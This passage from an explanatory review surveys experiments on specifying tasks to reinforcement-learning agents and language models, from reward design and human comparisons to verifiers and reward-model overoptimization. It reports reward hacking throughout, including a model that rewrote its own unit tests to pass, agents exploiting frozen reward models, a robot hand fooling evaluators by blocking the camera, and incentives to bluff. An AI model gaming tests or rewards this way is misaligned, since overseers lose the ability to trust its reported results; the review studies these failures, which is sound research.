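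Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the experts chose numbers by judging how good each situation was in itself. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards, and point to earlier research in which untrained people giving feedback made the same mistake.

Experts also overfitted their rewards, writing ones that worked well with one algorithm or setting and badly with others. Booth and colleagues first showed computationally that this can happen. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the task, and the ranking under one discount factor was almost unrelated to the ranking under another. One reward led to a score of about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99.

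They then looked at the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68 per cent) had rejected a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted. One expert rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. But the test left out the algorithm and settings that each expert had chosen, so some of the 15 may have chosen a poor reward without having tuned it to their own algorithm and settings.

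The study covers a single toy task with a known true score. The experts could also earn a bonus for the best trained agents, so they had a reason to help the agent learn quickly as well as to state the task correctly. Practitioners often face the same pressure. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

### Goals or rewards

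People without training in AI might find it easier to name a goal than to assign numerical rewards. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with 15 people, who watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and a reward (points for taking an action while some fact was true). For example, the robot might get 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. An answer was correct if it led to the behaviour in the video.

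| Version of the study | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that marked facts becoming false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts alone, suitcase task only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, people often included intermediate facts in the goal, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put it down by the end. This made the goal impossible to achieve. A reward can include such facts without harm, because the agent can collect the points on the way. In a follow-up with only five people, the videos made it clear which facts had stopped being true, and the difference between goals and rewards shrank to a single answer out of 15. The size of the difference in the main study therefore reflects the presentation more than goals in general.

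Goals took less work to write than rewards. Writing a reward took nearly twice as long, and people rated the effort at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. Thirteen of the 15 people found goals easier. Goals and rewards were about equally easy to read. When another 15 people picked which of three videos matched a given goal or reward, they were right 93 per cent of the time for goals and 91 per cent for rewards.

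Although 47 per cent of the rewards were correct in both studies, the results do not show that untrained people can write rewards as well as experts. Rani and colleagues used predictable tasks with six or seven facts, in which the agent could not get stuck in a loop, so the mistake that many of the experts made was unlikely to matter. The untrained people's rewards also had to work only in the situation shown in the video, whereas Booth and colleagues tested each reward in every layout. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and warn that they may not apply to larger or less predictable tasks.

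### Comparing demonstration, feedback and language

Ways of teaching are difficult to compare because people may be more used to one than another. For a pilot study reported in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011) asked 16 computer science students to teach an agent to balance a pole on a cart and to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Each student taught by demonstration and, using TAMER, by feedback.

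Agents that learned from demonstrations did better on both tasks. But 14 of the 16 students on the pole task, and 9 of the 13 who finished the car task, had been randomly assigned to use feedback first. When each method was used second, after practice with the other, demonstration and feedback gave almost equal results. After 11 students had finished, the researchers began telling the rest to give feedback more often. Agents then learned better from feedback and, unexpectedly, from demonstrations too. Knox and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. They concluded that people need more preparation to teach by feedback than to demonstrate by steering the agent, which is much like playing a video game.

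Teaching by language also depends on whether the teacher and the learner perceive the same things. The experiments in *Show or Tell?* used a cooperative teaching game in which they sometimes did not. This mismatch impaired teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. For example, a cleaning robot told to keep off the rug has to recognise a rug. Steering the robot around the rug avoids that problem, but doesn't show whether the rug is always forbidden or only when it is wet.

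## Experiments in games and simulated robots

Most studies of human teachers stop once a person has answered, so they don't show what an agent would do with the answers. To find out, researchers need a task whose result they can measure independently. They usually take a video game or simulated robot with a built-in score, hide that score from the agent, and train the agent on a substitute, such as human comparisons or a deliberately flawed reward. They then measure the agent's performance on the hidden score. If the substitute rises while the hidden score falls, the agent is exploiting the substitute.

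Because a computer can calculate the hidden score, it can stand in for the teacher by always choosing the clip with more points. Most of these experiments use this kind of simulated teacher for at least some of their results.

### Comparisons instead of a score

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues tested their comparison method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. They removed the score and made every run the same length. A simulated run normally ends when the robot falls over, and that alone can teach an agent that falling is bad.

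Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as the simulated teacher's to equally useful, except for a four-legged robot, where they were more useful. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

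With 1,400 simulated answers, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, probably because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. Rewarding intermediate steps as well as the goal can mislead an agent, as with the robot that keeps filling buckets, but here it made learning easier.

The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents with a simulated teacher never caught up with those trained on the score. In Q*bert, agents taught by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, agents taught by people did better than those trained on the score. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the score gives it little to learn from, but the human teachers rewarded any progress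 towards overtaking. Each result with human teachers comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable.

Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviour for which no score exists. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips, which worked, but they found the resulting backflips less elegant than those learned from comparisons. Their impression is the only measure, because there was no hidden score to check it against, and they had given the feedback themselves.

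In the same project, evaluators praised a simulated hand for a grasp it never made. The hand had moved between the object and the camera, which looked the same as grasping in the flat video image. The evaluators knew what they wanted and the algorithm followed their judgements, so the fault lay in the camera view. OpenAI could fix the problem only because someone noticed that the hand was empty, and it did so by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge. Lang and Forré describe the evaluators as only sometimes fooled, and OpenAI does not report how often it happened. The case is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce this failure, but not of how common it is.

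### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, taught agents to play nine games using both demonstrations and feedback. An expert game tester recorded three to nine rounds of each game. The agent first learned to imitate this play, then practised on a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons collected throughout training. A simulated teacher usually made the comparisons. In some runs, including those in the table, the researchers also generated comparisons automatically by ranking the tester's clips above the agent's early ones.

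| Game | Human demonstrator | Agent taught by demonstrations and comparisons | Agent taught by demonstrations and the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
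| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues count Pong and Enduro as the games in which the agent beat the demonstrator, which imitation alone cannot do by much. The agent's average in Breakout was also higher than the demonstrator's, but results varied widely between runs. It fell well short in the other six games. In five of those, the agent trained on the true score also fell short, so much of the gap comes from the learning algorithm rather than the teaching signal.

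Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. A player in these games has to make many correct moves before earning any points, so an untrained agent rarely does anything a teacher could prefer.

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether an agent would exploit a learned reward by taking the finished reward model from a successful run, freezing it, and training a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. When they kept collecting comparisons of clips during training, the score dropped only temporarily, because any loophole the agent found soon appeared in the clips and the teacher could mark it down. But the teacher was simulated and judged clips by the real score,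 so it recognised every loophole it was shown. A human teacher who mistook a robot's empty hand for a grasp would reward the loophole again.

Human contractors mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of the comparisons, which made little difference in most games. Their attempts to help the agent did more damage. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked the agent down for dying, which does not reduce the game's score, and the agent became passive. Like the owners who trained virtual dogs, the contractors judged each moment sensibly, but their combined judgements rewarded the wrong behaviour.

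The Seaquest experiment went wrong because Ibarz and colleagues set a penalty too low. The player steers a submarine that has to surface regularly. The researchers had hidden the end of each game from the agent and told the simulated teacher to subtract the penalty there instead. An agent that never surfaced lost less from the penalty than it gained from the extra time to shoot enemies.

### Flawed rewards and more capable agents

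An agent that searches more widely is more likely to find behaviour that a flawed reward scores too highly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine flawed rewards in four simulators: motorway traffic, pandemic lockdown rules, insulin for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a related quantity instead of the intended one, and some measured the right quantity in only part of the area. For each reward, the researchers trained neural networks of widely differing sizes.

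In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a motorway. The true objective is to keep the average journey time short, but the flawed reward measures average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and the agent's car is waiting to join. If it joins, all 20 slow down to 90 km/h, so the average is 90. If it stays on the ramp permanently, the others can drive at 100 km/h, and the average is 95 including the stationary car. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, which raised the average speed but prevented the waiting cars from finishing their journeys.

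For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as networks grew, and for four of these it fell abruptly at a certain size. An engineer who tested only smaller networks would have seen no sign of trouble. Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable by giving them finer control, better information or longer training, and in the cases they tried, this too tended to lower the true reward.

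Flawed rewards could cause harm even though most of them rose and fell with the true reward, including across runs by fully trained agents. Not every flaw was harmful. In Riverraid, one reward favoured staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks did better on both, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game carried on.

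Pan and colleagues' results support the claim that a reward that is safe for one agent may be unsafe for a stronger one. However, they designed the flaws themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real designers' mistakes matter. They also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Each of the three detectors they report did little better than guessing, or worse, in at least one of five tests.

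### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In the coin game, the agent learned to run to the end of the level even though the reward was correct, so better signals would not have helped. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran this experiment in CoinRun, where software generates a new layout of obstacles and enemies for each level. The coin is normally at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

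An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so a fair test has to allow for luck. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. Even this small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

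Changing only the teaching signal would not show the agent whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the end. In the training levels, an expert demonstrator would run to the right, an evaluator would prefer clips in which the agent reached the coin and the wall, and a formula such as "eventually touch the coin" would be true exactly when the agent reached the end. The agent learned whichever goal was easier, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that a direction is easier to learn than an object.

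Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent seek it far more reliably in new levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to teach the agent to find coins anywhere. The original levels had already differed in thousands of other ways, but the designers had to vary the one feature that separated the two goals. That is easy only if they have already thought of the wrong goal the agent might learn.

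A little variety in training did not always stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner. When they spread the cheese over a small area around the corner during training, the agent still tended to head for the corner, and it stopped only when the area was quite large.

They also built a game that rewards an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an extra key was almost always useful. When they reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although this delayed its reward. Like the agent that hoarded shields, it had learned to value keys for their own sake, though they were useful only for opening chests.

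In the maze game, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects, and the training data was consistent with both.

### Contests judged by people

A hidden score limits research to tasks that somebody can already score. The MineRL BASALT competitions, held in the building game Minecraft, avoided this limit. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) explains that the organisers deliberately chose tasks without reward functions. The four tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen and build a house. Teams could use any form of feedback, provided that contractors who knew Minecraft could give it after at most half an hour of extra instruction.

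People judged the results, and the organisers turned their judgements into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that rates players by who beats whom. *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives the normalised ratings for the three leading teams:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| Make a waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
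| Build an animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| Build a house | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

KAIROS won almost entirely because of its waterfalls. Each of the three was best at a different task, and none stood out at building houses. The ratings are relative, so the best-rated house may still have been poor. The 2022 contest kept human judges and TrueSkill, but asked teams to adapt large pretrained models with human feedback, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023).

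These tasks are closer than Pong to what people want from a household robot. But the experimenters no longer have a hidden score to check the judges' ratings against, so they could miss an agent that raised its rating by building a house that looked good only from where the judges stood.

### Repairing a written reward

Recent methods combine written rewards, demonstrations and feedback, so that one can correct another. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a flawed written reward and learns a correction to add to it. Each round trains an agent on the current reward, collects comparisons between the agent's runs and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and uses them to update the correction.

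In the traffic example, the written reward gives the blocked ramp 95 and the merging car 90, but an evaluator prefers the merging car. The correction could add more than 5 to the merging run or take more than 5 from the blocked one. The method favours lowering the blocked run's score, because written rewards usually go wrong by overrating bad behaviour. If the written reward already ranks two runs correctly, the method favours leaving it unchanged. Both tendencies weaken over the rounds, so that the evaluator's comparisons can eventually outweigh them.

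Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and in a small gardening game. After two updates, their method outperformed every rival except in the traffic task, where it tied with one that learned the whole reward from comparisons. By the end, it matched or beat every rival and the reference policy in all four tasks. In the insulin task, however, optimising the repaired reward for much longer eventually made the agent worse.

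Their insulin task also shows that the "true" objective in such experiments is the researchers' choice. They treated the patient's health as the true objective and a reward focused on cost as the flawed version. Pan and colleagues had done the reverse, taking the view of a patient who could not afford the safest treatment.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

Demonstrations can leave it unclear how much some features of a task matter, and a robot that can identify those features can ask about them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee. She keeps the cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. An earlier method sorts the features into those she taught well, those she neglected and those that don't matter. The robot keeps what it learned about the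 laptop, discards what it inferred about people, and treats a nearby apple as irrelevant. It then asks her to compare the most informative pairs of movements, and in practice the two movements in each pair differ mainly in their distance from people.

After five questions in simulation, the movements this robot rated highest were 13 per cent better than those of a robot that used the demonstrations unchanged. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8 per cent, after four questions.

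Merker and colleagues then tested the method with 12 people. Better-chosen questions improved what the robot learned. Telling people which feature the robot was unsure about also improved learning and made the questions easier to answer. In some simulations, however, this explanation helped at first but later did harm, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much weight to give the feature. The researchers had told everyone the four objectives and had given the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify those features itself or cope with people who were unsure what they wanted.

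### Specifying a reward without running the agent

All these methods rely on judging behaviour, which can be slow or dangerous to produce. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses imagined outcomes instead. Two language models, one acting as the person with the task and the other as a facilitator, together draw up a short list of measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. The software then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features. A person or a language model picks the better outcome in each pair, and these choices set each feature's weight.

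The researchers measured success by how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 real runs matched the true reward's ranking. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. In one insulin task, a reward that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description of the objective scored 0.27, ordering about 64 per cent of pairs correctly. When a language model instead used the same description to compare imagined outcomes, the resulting reward scored 0.85, or about 92 per cent of pairs. In one of the traffic tasks, writing the reward directly worked better.

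Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train any agents on the finished rewards. A good ranking of ordinary runs is encouraging, but in Pan and colleagues' experiments the larger networks exploited rewards that also tracked the true objective well on most runs. In another test, a program based on the true reward made the comparisons. The researchers had fitted that program to the same 500 runs they used for scoring, which may have inflated the results.

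### What simulated teachers leave out

The experiments on repairing rewards and on imagined outcomes used no human evaluators. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports that most robotics research on learning from preferences replaces people with a reward function to save money. A simulated teacher usually scores behaviour by the true reward, sometimes with random errors. Unlike a person, it can't be misled by a camera angle, and it doesn't reward a player just for hitting the ball.

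Success with a simulated teacher shows that a method can work if the answers reflect the task, but critics of human feedback dispute that people's answers do. Failures with a simulated teacher are more informative because they rule out human error as the cause. In three Atari games, agents exploited frozen reward models even though those models were trained on comparisons derived from the true score.

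Real teachers also differ from simulated ones in ways that researchers may not think to simulate. Zhu and colleagues had human experts supervise a simulated car and take over when it made mistakes. Some reacted too late, and others waited to see whether the car would recover by itself. Late takeovers taught the agent less, because they showed it how to avoid a crash at the last moment but not how to stay on course.

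## Experiments in training language models

Developers of language models use all three ways of teaching, often on the same model. They start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. They then use supervised fine-tuning, which applies behavioural cloning to example answers, many of them written by people. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next word.

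In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single numerical score. Instead of training the chatbot to earn higher scores, developers can use best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

For code and mathematics, developers can specify the task with a verifier, which checks answers automatically. For code, it might run unit tests, which compare a program's output with known results, and return 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

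### The rise and fall of the true score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of increasingly optimising a learned reward. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

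At first both scores rose. Later the gold score fell while the learned reward kept rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one, and let the original policy's gold score be zero. The gold scores then closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gain and β how fast errors in the learned reward erode it. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n would peak at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. It would fall back to zero at d = 4, which means choosing the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the scores for up to 60,000.

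Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Penalising divergence worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, by contrast, larger networks often exploited flawed rewards more.

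The gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out the errors people make when they choose an answer that only looks better, as they did with the robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball. But the rise and fall also occurs outside artificial set-ups. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes it as a recurring pattern in training runs with human feedback, in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

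### Newer tests

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to direct preference optimisation and similar methods. The formula fitted well with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. A quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the results don't show which curve is right.

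Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak grew in line with the square root of log M. By this formula, increasing M from 600 to about 10,000 raises the peak as much as increasing it from 10,000 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well.

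They also prove a limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve. If K is the divergence and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

standard deviations. Beyond a certain point, moving further from the original policy cannot raise this limit without more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, and they fitted the height of the peak but not the decline after it.

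In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their gold model was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79 per cent of the votes on new pairs of stories. They trained smaller models to predict the gold model's verdicts, then used them as judges when training the policies. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

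In some runs the gold rating, which works like a chess rating, rose and then fell. One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached 803 but ended at 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on fixed pairs of stories, but the verdict-only judges led to a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test therefore didn't show how useful it would be in training. The two kinds of judge had learned by different methods, so the written reasoning may not have caused the difference.

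With reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked at about step 130 of 460, while the two smallest peaked near the end. This differs from the earlier finding that a policy's size had little effect on when it peaked. The gold rating is an imperfect measure of quality. In one highly rated run with a verdict-only judge, 94 per cent of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A second AI judge preferred the stories from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm their advantage. Neither Raychev and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues refitted the 2022 formula for the decline, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

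### Combining a verifier with demonstrations

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared a verifier, demonstrations and a combination of the two on the same task. The model has to combine three or four whole numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). It returns one file with its solution and another with the test. The verifier runs the returned test, so the model can pass by rewriting it. The researchers measured true accuracy by running the original test.

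In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on demonstrations written by another AI model, o4-mini. A tenth of the demonstrations showed cheating. The researchers then trained copies of the fine-tuned model on 15,000 problems.

| Training after fine-tuning | True accuracy | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | little improvement | little |
| Verifier alone | gave up on the arithmetic | over 96% |
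| Imitation alone, using a discriminator | little improvement | little |
| Verifier and discriminator together | rose from 20% to 60% | about 1% |

The combined method did nearly as well as training with a test that the model could not change. Damani and colleagues also tried penalising the verifier-only model for diverging from the fine-tuned model, but it still cheated at both penalty strengths. They suggest that the penalty barely affects cheating answers because these can reuse most of the fine-tuned model's usual wording.

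The combination adds adversarial imitation to the verifier. The reward is

R = V × D,

where V is 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. For a given kind of answer, an ideal discriminator gives

D = ρ / (ρ + π),

where ρ is the share of demonstrations of that kind and π is the share of the model's own passing answers. If 90 per cent of those passing answers cheat and 10 per cent of the demonstrations do, a cheating answer gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one gets 0.9.

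Suppose the model can honestly solve one problem in five. With these values of D, honest attempts earn 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 on average and cheating earns 0.1, so the model earns more by making honest attempts. If the designer added V and D instead of multiplying them, and the discriminator gave honest failures 0.9 as well, both strategies would earn 1.1 on average. In the experiments, adding worked less well than multiplying on the number puzzles, but the choice made little difference when the model was fixing bugs.

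Cheating briefly increased around step 30 of the combined training, then fell to 1 per cent. It probably fell because the discriminator could identify cheating as the model's own work once it became common. The formula does not explain the final rate, because a perfect imitator would cheat 10 per cent of the time, as often as the demonstrations do.

Demonstrations can also supply information that a correct verifier leaves out. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to fix bugs in 22,000 programs from coding contests, with human-written fixes as the demonstrations. Training on both the verifier and the demonstrations raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, and the edits were about as small as people's. Training on the verifier alone gave similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. Imitation alone produced small edits but did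 not improve accuracy.

In a third task, an AI judge acted as the verifier by comparing the model's stories with human ones. The combined method raised the model's win rate from 2 to 22 per cent, according to a different judge. Training on the first judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but over half the stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human stories. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down. The researchers therefore gave it summaries of features such as plot and tone, which made training more stable but required them to specify which features to imitate.

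The discriminator had an easy clue in the number puzzles, because a cheating answer contained an altered test. Neither the verifier nor the discriminator would detect a cheating answer that looked just like a demonstration.

### Tests that let wrong programs through

The puzzle's verifier had one large loophole that worked for every problem. Ordinary test suites have many small loopholes, because a wrong program can pass a few tests by luck. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied how these small loopholes affect training and registered the main hypotheses in advance.

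Zhang used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extension that adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained two groups of copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five runs per group. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. Zhang then evaluated both groups with extra tests on 292 new tasks.

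The original tests gave about 8.4 percentage points more reward during training, but the group trained with them was only 0.2 points behind on the new tasks. The upper limit of that estimate was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model to find out which tests let wrong programs through. This check took little compute and was a good guide to where the errors would be. On the tasks it flagged, 46 per cent of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2 per cent on the others. Some extra tests were faulty, so a program that failed one was not always wrong. An audit of all 2,821 such programs found that about 48 per cent were really wrong (uncertainty range 36 to 61 per cent).

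Training did not make the model exploit the weak tests increasingly often. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed flat, and untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Two other small models gave similar results, and new 800-step runs with them also showed no increase in this share. The evidence is fairly strong for one of them, but for the other, a rise of about four percentage points would probably have gone undetected. Zhang also looked for harm on the new tasks with weak tests. The first model improved slightly less on them when trained with the original tests, but one of the others showed the opposite difference.

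A plausible explanation for the contrast with the number puzzles is that a model that learns to rewrite a test can do so for every problem, whereas a wrong program that passes three tests for one task is seldom useful for another. The model's demonstrations had also already shown it how to rewrite a test. In addition, right and wrong programs in the same group earn the same reward when both pass, so training doesn't favour the wrong ones.

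Zhang distinguishes these repeated errors from random ones. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that random errors in up to 15 per cent of verdicts did little harm to training. Egashira and colleagues (2026) made a verifier accept particular kinds of wrong answer, and in some cases training collapsed. The number of errors therefore matters less than whether the model can learn to produce the answers that the verifier wrongly accepts.

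### Scoring too high and scoring too low

A verifier that gives partial credit can score an answer too high or too low. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared the two on a task with a true score that software can calculate exactly. An access policy allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the user's role. The model explains a decision by naming the features behind it. The true score is mainly

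2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of named features that matter and R is the share of the necessary features that the model named.

One flawed verifier measured only how fully the named features determined the decision. If three features matter and the model names them along with five irrelevant ones, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the true score is 0.55, but this verifier still gives full marks.

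The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each verifier. Its true score on new policies started at 0.73. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only that the named features settle the decision | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only that no necessary feature is missing | 0.69 |
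| Checks only the decision | 0.71 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 0.64 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Uses another AI model to identify the named features | 0.87 |

The first two flawed verifiers gave scores that were too high, and the model trained with them learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. With the verifier that checked only the decision, nearly every answer soon got the decision right, so the rewards were equal and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The verifier with the missing rule did little harm because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

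Arunkumar and colleagues found that verifiers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low, after adjusting for how often each verifier ranked pairs of explanations wrongly. They then repeated the experiments with different software and a second model. The verifier that encouraged padding lowered the true score in all ten replications, clearly in seven. But the loss was never more than 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiments, and several planned tests failed to explain the difference. The damage ratio in the replications was 3.2, but this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

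Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on school mathematics by Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026), in which random wrong rejections did more harm than random wrong acceptances. The two results are compatible because a model can learn to pad its explanations but can't learn which wrong answers a verifier will accept at random.

### When bluffing pays

Tests can prove that a program is wrong, but not that it is right. Training a model to judge programs may therefore require rewarding some claims that cannot be checked. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked in *Honesty Is a Race* when such rewards teach a model to bluff.

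In their code task, the model can answer "correct" and receive b without any check. It can also answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which pays r if the input works. On a buggy program, "correct" always pays b, while "buggy" pays pr on average, where p is the model's chance of finding a working input. A simple comparison therefore predicts that the model stays honest if

pr/b > 1.

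If p is 0.7 and b is 1, r has to be more than about 1.43.

Programs that really are correct complicate this. Training on them makes the model more likely to answer "correct" everywhere, including on buggy programs. The condition for a training step to increase honesty is therefore

pr/b > 1 + κ,

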